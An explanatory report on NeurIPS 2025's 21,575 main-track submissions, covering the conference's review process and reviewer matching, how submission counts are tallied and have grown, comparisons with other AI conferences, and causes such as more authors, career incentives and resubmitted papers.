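# The 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025 and the strain on peer review

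## What NeurIPS is and how it reviews a paper

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is an annual research conference on machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. It began in 1987 and is one of the field's three leading conferences, along with ICML and ICLR. The 39th was held in December 2025 in San Diego, with a smaller meeting in Mexico City. It had about 26,400 registrants, up from 1,354 in 2010, according to the conference's fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025). Months before each meeting, researchers submit papers, volunteers review them, and a small team of organisers chooses which ones the conference will publish and present. In 2025 the main track, which takes general research papers, received 21,575 valid submissions, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

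In computing, the publication that counts is usually a peer-reviewed conference paper, whereas in most sciences it is the journal article that follows a conference talk. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) advised universities on behalf of the Computing Research Association to treat peer-reviewed conferences as the field's primary place of publication, "on par with or preferred to journals". A NeurIPS acceptance can therefore count in hiring or promotion as a good journal article would in biology.

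The computer scientist Boaz Barak defended this arrangement, partly on practical grounds, in *Computer Science Should Stay Young*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM. A journal editor has to find reviewers for one manuscript at a time, whereas a conference lines up its reviewers before the deadline and has them judge the papers as a batch, though all the work then arrives at once. Barak, who had done both jobs, estimated that at the journal's pace he would have needed decades to handle the papers he handled in six months as chair of a theory conference.

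### The three tracks

NeurIPS 2025 had three tracks for papers, each with its own chairs. The main track alone received 21,575 submissions. The Datasets and Benchmarks track, which began in 2021, takes papers that contribute a dataset or a test for AI systems. Its chairs wrote in *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) that they had adopted most of the main track's procedure. The two tracks had the same dates, but under NeurIPS's call for the Datasets and Benchmarks track (2025), submissions were single-blind, meaning reviewers could know who the authors were, and authors had to supply their code. Authors could not submit the same paper to both tracks.

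The Position Paper track, new in 2025, takes arguments about questions facing the field. It departed furthest from the usual process because its chairs replaced the authors' written reply to reviewers with a survey. The chairs accepted 40 of the 496 papers that remained after withdrawals and first screening, NeurIPS (2025) reported that October.

### Submission and desk rejection

Authors submitting to the main track had to register a title and abstract by 11 May 2025 and upload the full paper by 15 May. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2025* limited the main text to nine pages, not counting references, a compulsory checklist on matters such as reproducibility and ethics, and optional technical appendices. Authors who registered a vague placeholder abstract risked losing their place, and they could not add or drop a co-author after 11 May.

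NeurIPS ran its review process on OpenReview, a web platform that takes in papers, hosts reviews and carries messages between the people involved. Each co-author needed a profile there with current affiliations and past publications, which the organisers used to detect conflicts of interest and match papers with reviewers. Each paper's authors also had to nominate one co-author to review for the conference. *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025* (Koniusz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presented this duty as part of a partnership between authors and organisers. During review, only the committee members assigned to a paper could see it. After the decisions, NeurIPS published the reviews and discussions of accepted papers, and authors whose papers were rejected could choose to have theirs published too.

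In a desk rejection, the organisers turn a paper down without sending it to reviewers, because it breaks a rule or has an obvious defect. On the main track, the grounds included author names left in the text, shrunken margins, an out-of-date OpenReview profile, and simultaneous review by another conference or journal.

Desk rejection can also involve a good deal of judgement, as it did on the Position Paper track. Engelhardt and Gorman (2025) reported in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* that they had desk-rejected 140 of 657 submissions (21%), for reasons that included arguments they had trouble understanding and titles that did not match the argument. People did all the screening without AI and checked every rejected paper a second time, which is feasible for 657 papers.

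### Matching papers to reviewers

Reviewers are volunteer researchers, and each can review only a small share of the submissions. From 17 to 21 May they bid by looking through the submissions and marking how much they would like to review particular ones. The default minimum is 50 bids per reviewer, according to OpenReview's manual page on the *Bid Stage*.

The other input is a computed measure of expertise, which OpenReview calls an affinity score. *How to Compute Affinity Scores Manually*, from OpenReview, describes it as a number between 0 and 1. A language model produces the score by comparing the text of a submission with the reviewer's publications. A conference can then combine the affinity score and the reviewer's bid into one number for each paper-reviewer pair, which research such as *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* (2023) calls the similarity score.

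Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) described how NeurIPS turned these numbers into an assignment. In 2024 reviewers bid at five levels, from "Very Low" to "Very High", and the organisers gave each level a value and added it to the affinity score. Write $s_{p,r}$ for the resulting similarity between paper $p$ and reviewer $r$, and let $x_{p,r}$ equal 1 if the reviewer gets the paper and 0 otherwise. The standard method looks for the assignment with the highest total similarity:

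$$\max_{x}\ \sum_{p}\sum_{r} s_{p,r}\,x_{p,r}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{r} x_{p,r}=k\ \text{for each paper},\quad \sum_{p} x_{p,r}\le m\ \text{for each reviewer}$$

Here $k$ is the number of reviewers every paper needs and $m$ is the most papers one reviewer may receive. The method maximises the sum over the whole conference, so a paper can still get a mediocre match if the people who know its subject best already have $m$ papers.

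A dishonest reviewer can use bids to get hold of a friend's paper, and several computer science conferences have uncovered "collusion rings" of authors and reviewers who did this. NeurIPS 2024 therefore added randomness to the assignment, so that no reviewer had more than a 90% probability of receiving any given paper. Xu and colleagues found that the randomised assignment kept 98% of the total similarity of the best possible assignment. In 2025 the program chairs went further by relying less on bids and more on OpenReview's matching. They thought the change was worthwhile but acknowledged that it had probably introduced different kinds of noise into the reviews.

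The text comparison gives a reviewer with no publications on OpenReview an affinity of zero with every submission. Xu and colleagues noticed that some people in the 2024 pool had received one paper or none, and that most of them had either no known affinity scores or no bids. Recruiting a newcomer therefore does not guarantee a reviewer whom the software can match to papers.

### The review and its scores

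Reviewers received their papers on 29 May and had until 2 July. They could not pass the work on to a student or colleague, because NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* ruled out sub-reviewers. On the form, they summarised the paper in their own words, set out its strengths and weaknesses, and rated its quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4. They also listed questions for the authors, ideally three to five whose answers could change their opinion. Finally, they gave the paper an overall score from 1 to 6.

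| Overall score | Label | Description, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Strong accept | Technically flawless, with groundbreaking impact on at least one area of AI |
| 5 | Accept | Technically solid, with high impact on one sub-area or moderate-to-high impact on several areas |
| 4 | Borderline accept | Technically solid; reasons to accept outweigh reasons to reject |
| 3 | Borderline reject | Technically solid; reasons to reject, such as limited evaluation, outweigh reasons to accept |
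| 2 | Reject | For instance, technical flaws, weak evaluation or inadequate reproducibility |
| 1 | Strong reject | For instance, well-known results or unaddressed ethical problems |

The scale has no midpoint, and NeurIPS asked reviewers to use 3 and 4 sparingly. Both scores describe a technically solid paper, so a reviewer choosing between them is deciding whether to recommend accepting work they consider sound. Two competent reviewers can easily disagree about that.

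Reviewers give a confidence score from 1 to 5 alongside the overall score. A 5 means the reviewer is absolutely certain, knows the related work very well and has checked the mathematics carefully. A 3 means the reviewer is fairly confident but has not checked such details carefully, and a 1 means the review is an educated guess. NeurIPS advised readers of these reviews not to rely on the confidence score, since it may be "more a measure of personality".

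*Rejoinder* (2026), part of a statistical discussion of peer review at ICML, treats review as an attempt to estimate a paper's quality from a few noisy scores, typically three to five. OpenReview displays the average score prominently, and according to the same article, that average anchors attention and shapes the decisions that follow. NeurIPS, however, told area chairs not to focus too much on the scores and to judge the comments instead.

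### From reviews to a decision

An area chair (AC) oversees the reviews of a set of papers. NeurIPS's *2025 Area Chair (AC) Guidelines* made ACs responsible for chasing late reviewers, sending back poor reviews for improvement and finding replacements. The calendar set aside 3 to 9 July for inviting emergency reviewers and 10 to 20 July for their work. According to NeurIPS's *2025 Senior Area Chair (SAC) Guidelines*, each SAC oversaw about ten ACs and had to make sure that every paper had at least three good reviews before its authors saw them. Five program chairs, above the SACs, ran the main track.

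Reviewing on the main track is double-blind. Reviewers and ACs do not see the authors' names, and authors never learn who reviewed their paper. SACs and program chairs can see the authors' names, which helps them catch conflicts of interest that the software missed. Authors may post the same paper online under their own names while it is under review, so anonymity depends partly on reviewers following NeurIPS's instruction not to look for the authors' names.

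From 24 to 30 July, authors wrote their rebuttals, which are answers to the reviews. NeurIPS's FAQ for authors (2025) set a limit of 10,000 characters per review. Authors could report new results but could not upload a revised paper, and reviewers saw the rebuttals only after the week ended. Reviewers and authors then had a week of open discussion, until 6 August. The reviewers spent the next week talking to the AC without the authors.

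By 20 August the AC had to write a meta-review, which summarises the reviews and the discussion and recommends a decision. An AC could overrule the reviewers, but if they were unanimous, the AC had to write something as thorough as a full review, and NeurIPS suggested getting an extra opinion first. From 21 to 27 August each AC went through the recommendations with the SAC, who compared them with those of other ACs so that similar papers would get similar decisions, which the organisers call calibration. Between 28 August and 10 September the SACs took the borderline and disputed cases to the program chairs, who made the final decisions. NeurIPS was due to notify authors on 18 September.

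Several people have a formal role in the decision, but in practice it depends heavily on the area chair (AC). In *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), a post addressed to area chairs, the organisers wrote that an AC's judgement about how to weigh the reviews "largely determines our program".

### The cost of one more paper

The decision date came 18 weeks after the full-paper deadline, and reviewers had about five of those weeks to read papers and write reviews. In 2024, the standard matching method would have produced 62,916 paper-reviewer pairs, or about four per submission. At that ratio, a thousand more papers require about four thousand more reviews. NeurIPS also expected area chairs to know the technical content of every paper assigned to them, so each submission needs at least one more informed reader, a meta-review, and discussion between area chairs and senior area chairs.

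A journal with too many manuscripts can make its authors wait, but a conference has to finish reviewing in time for a fixed date. When some authors asked in 2025 why they could not answer objections that an area chair had raised after the rebuttal, the program chairs replied that doing this fairly would add weeks to the timeline and derail conference planning. Barak had earlier pointed out that if a community writes X papers a year and is willing to spend Y hours reviewing them, the average paper gets Y/X hours, however anyone organises the work.

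OpenReview's matching software has the same limit. According to *How to run a paper matching* in OpenReview's manual, the software returns the error "No Solution" when the reviews needed (papers multiplied by reviewers per paper) exceed the reviews available (reviewers multiplied by the most papers each may take). In the manual's example, organisers need 150 reviews but have people for at most 100. They must then recruit more reviewers, give each one more papers or settle for fewer reviews per paper.

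Matching a reviewer to a paper doesn't guarantee a review. In 2025 the Position Paper track had fewer than 500 papers to review, while the main track had more than forty times as many. Even so, more of the Position Paper track's reviewers than expected failed to finish or stopped responding. The chairs needed so many emergency reviewers that they missed their deadline, and their decisions came out so late that they overlapped with other conferences.

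## How many papers were submitted

### What 21,575 counts

NeurIPS reported at the end of September 2025 that its main track had received 21,575 valid submissions, of which the program chairs had accepted 5,290 (24.52%). RIKEN AIP (2025), a Japanese AI research centre, described the 21,575 as "full paper submissions", so the figure seems to exclude authors who registered a title and abstract in May but never uploaded a paper. Of the accepted papers, 4,525 were posters, 688 were spotlights (papers that the organisers single out for attention) and 77 were orals, which the authors present as talks.

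The program chairs did not define "valid" or say whether the 21,575 includes papers that were later withdrawn or desk-rejected. Such papers can be a large share of the total. ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference. Authors withdrew 5,042 of these and the organisers desk-rejected 779, which left about 13,700 to receive a final decision. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers. Its published acceptance rate of 27.4% is a share of all valid submissions, and the rate among papers that received a final decision was 39%.

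Published totals for the same conference can differ because compilers follow different conventions. Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, a community-run table of counts since the first conference in 1987, includes withdrawn and desk-rejected papers in its totals but subtracts some papers that authors withdrew after the decision.

### The other tracks and the figure of 25,000

Almost all of the surge in submissions in 2025 was in the main track. The Datasets and Benchmarks track received 1,995 submissions, 10% more than the 1,820 it received in 2024. Between 2023 and 2024, the number had risen by 84%, from 987. The track's chairs thought it had begun to stabilise. They had also tightened the requirements for hosting and documenting a dataset, which may have put some authors off.

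Together the two tracks received 23,570 submissions. No paper is counted twice, because authors had to choose one track and NeurIPS did not transfer papers between them after the deadline.

In May, Engelhardt and Gorman reported 657 submissions to the Position Paper track, but the track's retrospective on the NeurIPS blog that October gives "nearly 700". The later figure may be a generous rounding, or it may include papers that authors withdrew before the screening. Using the lower figure, the three tracks received 24,227 submissions in total, 89% of them in the main track.

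Larger numbers circulated well before NeurIPS published its own. In mid-2025, Joanne wrote in *Submission Tsunami at NeurIPS 2025*, a post on a peer-review forum, that the main track had received roughly 25,000 papers. The post gave no source, and its figure was 16% too high. Other online posts gave figures above 30,000.

There are two plausible explanations, though neither is confirmed. The three tracks add up to nearly 25,000 submissions, so someone may have reported the total for the whole conference as the main track's. Or the number may be a count of abstracts made in the four days between the abstract and full-paper deadlines, which would be higher than the final count because some authors register an abstract and then don't finish the paper. Registered abstracts are the better guess for the figures above 30,000, since no combination of the 2025 tracks adds up to that many.

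### Growth since 2014

Counts of main-track submissions have to come from several sources, and some are more reliable than others. Only the figures for 2020, 2024 and 2025 are official. *Position* (2025), a case for bringing AI into peer review, gives 1,678 for 2014. Joanne's forum post gives 3,240 for 2017. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026), a simulation study of conference reviewing, gives 9,122 for 2021 and 30,709 for 2026.

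The number for 2023 can be worked out from NeurIPS's *Fact Sheet* (2024). According to the fact sheet, 502 papers went to ethics review in 2023, and these were 3.77% of all submissions. Dividing gives the total for both tracks, and taking away the 987 datasets papers leaves the main track:

$$\frac{502}{0.0377}-987\approx 12{,}300$$

For 2024, the same division (958 papers ÷ 5.48%) gives a total within ten papers of the official one, so the method is accurate enough for a rounded figure.

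| Year | Main-track submissions | Average growth per year since the previous row | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,678 | – | *Position* |
| 2017 | 3,240 | 25% | Joanne (forum post) |
| 2020 | 9,467 | 43% | NeurIPS |
| 2021 | 9,122 | −4% | Arbuzov and colleagues |
| 2023 | about 12,300 | 16% | Calculated from NeurIPS |
| 2024 | 15,671 | 27% | NeurIPS |
| 2025 | 21,575 | 38% | NeurIPS |
| 2026 | 30,709 | 42% | Arbuzov and colleagues, citing RIKEN AIP |

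From 2020 to 2025 the main track grew by about 18% a year on average:

$$\left(\frac{21{,}575}{9{,}467}\right)^{1/5}-1\approx 0.18$$

This average depends on the starting year. Submissions fell slightly in 2021, and growth from then to 2025 averaged 24% a year. The Datasets and Benchmarks track also opened in 2021, and it now receives papers of the kind that were counted in the 9,467 submissions for 2020. Adding that track's papers to the 2025 total raises the average since 2020 to 20%.

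An average of 18% does not describe any recent year well, because growth was below that rate at the start of the period and more than twice that rate at the end. Submissions would double in a little over four years at 18% a year, but in just over two at the 2025 rate. They nearly doubled between 2024 and 2026.

Submissions grew faster in percentage terms between 2017 and 2020, when they rose by an average of 43% a year. LLMs were not yet in wide use then, so a jump the size of 2025's is not in itself evidence that AI wrote the papers. But the number of papers added in 2025 was new. The main track gained about 6,200 submissions over those three earlier years and 5,904 in 2025 alone. In 2026 it gained another 9,134, twelve more than it received in all of 2021.

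The acceptance rate changed little. It was 25.8% in 2024, 24.5% in 2025 and, on RIKEN AIP's figures, 25.7% in 2026. As submissions rose, the conference published many more papers (4,037, then 5,290, then 7,900), but the number it did not accept grew more in absolute terms, from 11,634 in 2024 to 22,809 in 2026. That 2026 figure is higher than the total number of papers submitted to the main track in 2025, which was 21,575.

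Extrapolating from any of these growth rates is a bad idea. Joanne used the 25,000 figure to calculate growth of 29% a year since 2017 and projected a million submissions around 2040. The same calculation gives 2048 with the official count and the 18% average, and 2036 with the 42% growth of 2026.

### The count in the press

Journalists cited the total in early 2026, usually as a measure of how far AI-written papers had overwhelmed the conference. Melissa Heikkilä cited it in the Financial Times in early February. On 1 February, the cryptocurrency platform MEXC reposted *Researchers say AI “slop” is distorting science, push for mandatory disclosure* (2026), an article that summarises a report without naming it. The article compares 21,575 papers in 2025 with 17,491 in 2024 and 9,467 in 2020. According to the article, researchers disagree about how much of the rise is due to AI tools.

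The 2024 figure in MEXC's article, 17,491, is not comparable with the other two. It combines 15,671 main-track submissions with 1,820 datasets submissions, while the 2025 figure of 21,575 covers the main track alone. Comparing these two figures understates the growth, putting it at 23%. Main-track submissions grew by 38%, and submissions to both tracks together grew by 35%, from 17,491 to 23,570.

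This mistake is easy to make from the official NeurIPS fact sheets. The 2024 sheet gives the combined total of 17,491 first, then breaks it down by track. The 2025 sheet lists 21,575 simply as "Submissions", on a page that also mentions three tracks. Comparing the two headline numbers gives an increase of 23%.

*Position* also uses the combined 17,491, but with better reason, because it compares that figure with the 1,678 submissions of 2014, when NeurIPS had no separate track for datasets. It finds growth of about 26% a year. The main track alone gives 25%, so the choice makes little difference to the growth rate over ten years.

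The Decoder, a news site about AI, overstated the growth when it reported that submissions had increased by "more than 220 percent" between 2020 and 2025. The 2025 total is about 228% *of* the 2020 total, so the increase was about 128%.

### The count for 2026

Arbuzov and colleagues cite the research centre RIKEN AIP, not the conference, for the figures of 30,709 valid main-track submissions and 7,900 acceptances at NeurIPS 2026. There is good reason to trust the submission figure, because RIKEN AIP's counts for 2024 and 2025 match the official numbers exactly. Its 2024 count was 15,671 full papers (RIKEN AIP, 2024).

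The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel gave a much higher number in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (Raffel, 2026), writing that NeurIPS had received "around 40,000" submissions, up from around 20,000 the year before. Raffel's figures are loosely rounded, but rounding doesn't explain the gap between 30,709 and 40,000. The post dates from 24 June, when papers were still under review, so the number may include abstracts without papers, incomplete submissions or other tracks. Raffel mentioned it in passing, in an essay about new kinds of journal, and gave no source. For the main track, 30,709 is the better figure.

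### Other conferences

The other large AI conferences held between NeurIPS 2025 and NeurIPS 2026 each received roughly 20,000 submissions or more, so the NeurIPS total was not unusual.

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025, main track | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| AAAI-26, main technical track | 23,680 | 4,167 | 17.6% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
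| ICML 2026 | 23,918 | 6,352 | 26.6% |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | 30,709 | 7,900 | 25.7% |

ICLR has grown faster than NeurIPS. Its submissions rose by 60% in one year, from 7,262 in 2024 to 11,603 in 2025, and by another 68% in 2026, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026). The paper's sources do not all count submissions at the same stage, but such differences are far too small to explain why the total nearly tripled in two years. Arbuzov and colleagues, citing a Nature news article of October 2026, wrote that ICLR 2027 looked set to receive more than 60,000 submissions.

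Sources disagree on how many papers were submitted to ICML 2026. RIKEN AIP (2026) gave 23,918. Briefly's *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science*, a digest of a Nature article, gives "more than 24,000", over twice ICML's 2025 total. *Rejoinder* gives 26,600 valid submissions and calls ICML 2026 the largest machine-learning conference up to that point. The totals may come from different stages, before and after withdrawals. All three are higher than the 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025, though NeurIPS 2026 later passed ICML 2026.

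The figures for AAAI-26, the January 2026 meeting of a conference that covers all of AI, come from a notice by RIKEN AIP (2025) about its own papers at that meeting. The notice labels the figures "AAAI-25", apparently by mistake. Posts online put submissions to AAAI-26 above 29,000, again thousands more than the number published with the acceptance rate.

The first four rows of the table add up to almost 89,000 submissions to four conferences in a single cycle. The number of distinct papers was smaller, because a paper that one conference rejects in September can be submitted to another within weeks.

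## More authors, stronger incentives and resubmitted papers

Submissions to machine-learning conferences were rising steeply before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. NeurIPS submissions rose 38% in 2020, according to the technology news site Synced (2020), then dipped slightly in 2021. In 2025 they also rose 38%.

The turning points are easier to see at ICLR, because *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) gives a count for every year. The study examines which ICLR papers changed the direction of later work, and its totals for 2024 and 2025 are slightly higher than those in other sources.

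| ICLR edition | Submissions | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 489 | – |
| 2018 | 1,012 | 107% |
| 2019 | 1,569 | 55% |
| 2020 | 2,593 | 65% |
| 2021 | 3,009 | 16% |
| 2022 | 3,422 | 14% |
| 2023 | 4,955 | 45% |
| 2024 | 7,401 | 49% |
| 2025 | 11,663 | 58% |

ICLR's deadline falls in the autumn before the meeting, so authors submitted the 4,955 papers for 2023 in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. Submissions rose almost as much for the 2023 meeting as for the 2024 one. Growth at ICLR also slowed in 2021 and 2022, which suggests that the dip at NeurIPS had a wider cause than the new Datasets and Benchmarks track, and the pandemic is the obvious guess.

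### More authors or more papers each

A conference can receive more papers because more people write them or because each person writes more. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, separated the two by dividing each paper equally among its authors, so that each of four co-authors gets credit for a quarter of a paper. The number of papers $P$ then equals the number of distinct authors $A$ multiplied by the average credit per author $Q$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which splits the growth into two parts:

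$$\ln\frac{P_{\text{late}}}{P_{\text{early}}}=\ln\frac{A_{\text{late}}}{A_{\text{early}}}+\ln\frac{Q_{\text{late}}}{Q_{\text{early}}}$$

From 2017 to 2025, ICLR submissions grew 23.9-fold and the number of distinct authors grew 25.0-fold. On a log scale, author growth accounts for about 101% of the increase ($\ln 25.0/\ln 23.9\approx 101\%$), because the number of submissions divided by the number of authors fell slightly. Li and colleagues identified ICLR authors by name alone, so they counted people with the same name as one author, but the errors would have to be very large to overturn this result.

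The average ICLR author appeared on 37% more submissions in 2025 than in 2017, and the average team grew by 44%. At NeurIPS, the mean number of authors per accepted paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026).

The pattern continued after ChatGPT's release. Growth in the number of authors explains 98.9% of the increase from 2022 to 2025 in computer science preprints on arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for review. The share is 91.1% if each paper is credited only to its first-listed author, who has usually done most of the work.

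People who posted computer science papers in both 2021 and 2025 raised their output by 41%, from 0.70 to 0.99 papers a year in divided credit. The 98.9% therefore does not mean that individual researchers are no more productive than before. Newcomers since 2021 averaged 0.33 and made up two-thirds of all authors in 2025, which pulled the overall average back down. By Li and colleagues' figures, the established authors' extra output comes to about 19,700 papers, roughly a quarter of the net increase. Some of that extra output reflects seniority, since a doctoral student in 2021 may have been running a group by 2025.

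A few very prolific authors cannot explain the surge. Shaochen Zhong's *Position* (2026), which argues for rewarding reviewers with credits, reports that the most prolific author at ICLR 2025 was on 42 submissions and the hundredth was on 14. But the most prolific first author led only 7 submissions, the 25th led 4 and the 50th led 3. The top hundred first authors can therefore have led at most about 420 of the 11,663 submissions, or under 4%. Zhong suspects that a cap on papers per author, such as the limit of 20 that ICLR set for 2027, mostly removes names from author lists while the papers still get submitted.

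### Where the new authors come from

About three-quarters of the people who first posted a computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. The number arriving each year from outside computer science grew about 20-fold over that period, while the number who had already published in the field grew 7-fold. Of the 26,104 who came from outside the field in 2024, 40% had published mainly in the life sciences and medicine and 35% in engineering.

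The program chairs of NeurIPS 2025 wrote that the conference had widened in topic and that people were joining from backgrounds "ranging from statistical physics to psychology". They also mentioned that LLMs were a popular subject. In Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, five spellings of "large language model" occur 584 times among the keywords of the 5,526 public main-track papers, nearly all of which were accepted.

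LLMs can therefore raise submissions by giving researchers something new to study, even if nobody uses them to write papers. A different *Position* paper, from 2025, which calls the current conference model unsustainable, found that the number of published AI conference papers had risen almost exponentially for a decade, to 21,400 in 2024, while theory and systems research stayed fairly stable. It attributed the steep growth of 2023 and 2024 to the spread of LLMs. A rise after November 2022 could come from research on LLMs or from their use in writing, so its timing is weak evidence for AI-assisted writing.

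There is less evidence about countries of origin. In 2020 Google headed the list of affiliations on accepted papers with 503, followed by Stanford and MIT, according to Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2020 Venue Overview*. In 2025 Tsinghua University came first with 859 and Peking University second. The top of the list has clearly shifted towards China, but these are almost entirely accepted papers, so they don't show which countries the extra submissions came from.

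### What authors gain from a paper

Hiring committees, funders and promotion panels all treat a conference acceptance as evidence that the work is good (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, 2026). A paper probably also helps people applying for a doctorate, though the evidence for this is weaker.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021) wrote in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that companies had also begun to consider publications at top conferences in performance reviews. They thought this unwise because the number of papers a person gets accepted over a short period depends heavily on which reviewers they happen to get. The academic and corporate job markets also overlap. AI World noted in its analysis of NeurIPS 2025 that many leading authors hold posts at both a university and a major AI lab.

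Rising averages can raise expectations too far. Li and colleagues followed the 5% of authors who had written the most first-author papers in 2018–2020. Among those still publishing, mean output rose by about a third from 2021 to 2025, but the median stayed at two papers a year. A committee that raised its standard in line with the mean would expect more than the typical member of this very productive group had published.

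Authors have little to lose by submitting a paper once they have written it. Zhong argues that they face essentially no immediate penalty for sending in an unfinished manuscript or resubmitting a rejected one without fixing its flaws. Most of the burden falls on reviewers, who get almost nothing in return. *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (2026) calls this a tragedy of the commons because each author uses some of the reviewers' limited attention but bears only a small part of the burden.

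Fear of public embarrassment cannot be a very strong deterrent to premature submission, because ICLR makes its submissions and reviews public and has grown faster than NeurIPS. In 2021 NeurIPS acknowledged that it was giving up this deterrent by keeping rejected papers private unless their authors chose otherwise, which it did to spare junior researchers harmful public criticism.

### Kevin Zhu and Algoverse

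In December 2025 the Guardian reported on Kevin Zhu, a recent computer science graduate of the University of California, Berkeley, who claimed to have published 113 AI papers that year. NeurIPS was hosting 89 of them the week of the report. Zhu runs Algoverse, a company that teaches AI research to high-school and college students, many of whom co-authored the papers. Each student pays $3,325 for a 12-week online course and is expected to submit work to AI conferences, according to Landymore's retelling of the Guardian's account, *AI “Research” Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say*.

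NextShark's *AI research boom draws scrutiny after single author claims 113 papers* reports that Zhu advertised "100+ top conference papers in the past year" on LinkedIn, and that the papers range from locating nomadic herders in sub-Saharan Africa to assessing skin lesions and translating Indonesian dialects. Hany Farid, a computer science professor at Berkeley, called the papers a "disaster", said that Zhu could not have contributed meaningfully to so many, and suspected that AI tools had produced the work.

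Zhu neither confirmed nor denied that AI had written any of the papers. Zhu told the Guardian that the teams used ordinary software, such as spellcheckers and reference managers, and sometimes had a language model copy-edit or clarify the text.

Zhu's 89 papers would have made up only 0.4% of the 21,575 submissions even if all of them had been in the main track, so they don't support Landymore's claim that people like Zhu are to blame for the volume. Most of the 89 cannot have been in the main track, because Zhu is not among the eight most frequent authors in Paper Copilot's list, which covers nearly every accepted main-track paper. The most frequent author there has 25 papers and the eighth has 12. The rest of Zhu's papers were probably in workshops, which are smaller meetings within the conference that select their own papers. Workshop papers do not count towards the main-track total.

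The case is better evidence about incentives. Students pay thousands of dollars for a course that ends in a conference submission, so they evidently expect to benefit from having a paper.

### Rejected papers that come back

*A Revised Publication Model for ECML PKDD* (2012), a proposal for a European machine-learning conference, already listed resubmission as a possible leading cause of high submission counts. In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to declare what they had changed in previously rejected papers, according to *Prior and Prejudice* (2020).

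A simple model shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that $n$ new papers arrive in each round of conferences. The conferences accept a share $a$ of everything they receive, and authors resubmit a share $r$ of the rejected papers in the next round. Once the total $T$ has settled down, it consists of the new papers plus the returning ones:

$$T=n+r(1-a)\,T\qquad\text{so}\qquad T=\frac{n}{1-r(1-a)}$$

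The term $r(1-a)$ is also the share of submissions that a conference has rejected before. With an acceptance rate of 25%, close to that of NeurIPS, the model gives:

| Share of rejected papers that return ($r$) | Total submissions | Share of submissions rejected before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 × $n$ | 23% |
| 0.6 | 1.8 × $n$ | 45% |
| 0.8 | 2.5 × $n$ | 60% |

These values of $r$ are illustrative. The best evidence for the real value comes from tracing rejected papers, which gives a rough lower limit. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 427 of them, or 34%, in other publications. The most common destination was AAAI, whose deadline came six days after the NeurIPS decisions. That count excludes papers that authors resubmitted but never got accepted, so $r$ must have been higher than 0.34.

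*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* found a similar share for ICLR. Of 24,900 rejected submissions, 28.8% later appeared on arXiv or in an indexed publication, and ICLR accepted 280 in a later year. The 28.8% figure is harder to interpret because some authors may have posted a preprint without resubmitting, while others may have resubmitted and been rejected again, leaving no trace.

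The evidence for the higher values in the table is weaker. *NeurIPS 2020 stats*, a Telegram post, estimated that about a third of the submissions to ICLR 2021 were papers that NeurIPS had just rejected. This is one person's rough estimate, but if it is right, the table's 45% is plausible, because ICLR would also have received papers rejected by other conferences. *Science Utopia?* (2026) uses LLMs to simulate a research community. By the tenth year of the simulation, total submissions reached 2.6 to 2.8 times the number of first submissions, slightly above the last row of the table.

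The formula applies only when the number of new papers stays constant, but machine-learning conferences are still growing. If the number of new papers increases by a share $g$ each round, the resubmitted papers come from an earlier, smaller round, and the multiplier becomes $1/(1-r(1-a)/(1+g))$. With growth of 38% a year and three rounds a year, $g$ is about 0.11, which lowers the multiplier from 1.8 to 1.7 for $r=0.6$ and from 2.5 to 2.2 for $r=0.8$.

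A constant multiplier makes the total larger but doesn't make it grow faster. If authors always resubmit the same share of rejected papers, and conferences always accept the same share of submissions, a 38% rise in the total still requires a 38% rise in new papers. Resubmission can explain a surge only if $r$ rises or $a$ falls, and the acceptance rate at NeurIPS has barely changed. A rise in $r$ from 0.6 to 0.8 would eventually increase the total by 37.5%, close to the 38% growth of 2025. There is no evidence of an increase that large, but a smaller one could have added to the surge.

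The model also treats all papers alike. Real authors have some idea of how good their work is, and many give up on weak papers. At ICLR 2025 authors withdrew a quarter of the reviewed papers, including 56% of those in the lowest-scoring tenth, according to Arbuzov and colleagues. They will have submitted some of these papers to another conference and abandoned others.

*A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023) models authors' decisions about whether to submit. Because reviewers make mistakes, authors find it worthwhile to submit papers below the conference's standard and to keep resubmitting them. The gap between the official standard and the one authors apply widens as acceptance becomes more valuable to them and narrows as reviews become more accurate. In this model, $r$ therefore depends on authors' incentives and the quality of reviewing.

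Rising submissions can start a vicious circle, which Bergstrom and Gross (2026) describe for journals in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*. More submissions force editors to use less qualified reviewers or to ask more of the ones they have. Reviews become less accurate, so more authors submit to journals that would probably reject their papers if reviews were more accurate, and submissions rise again.

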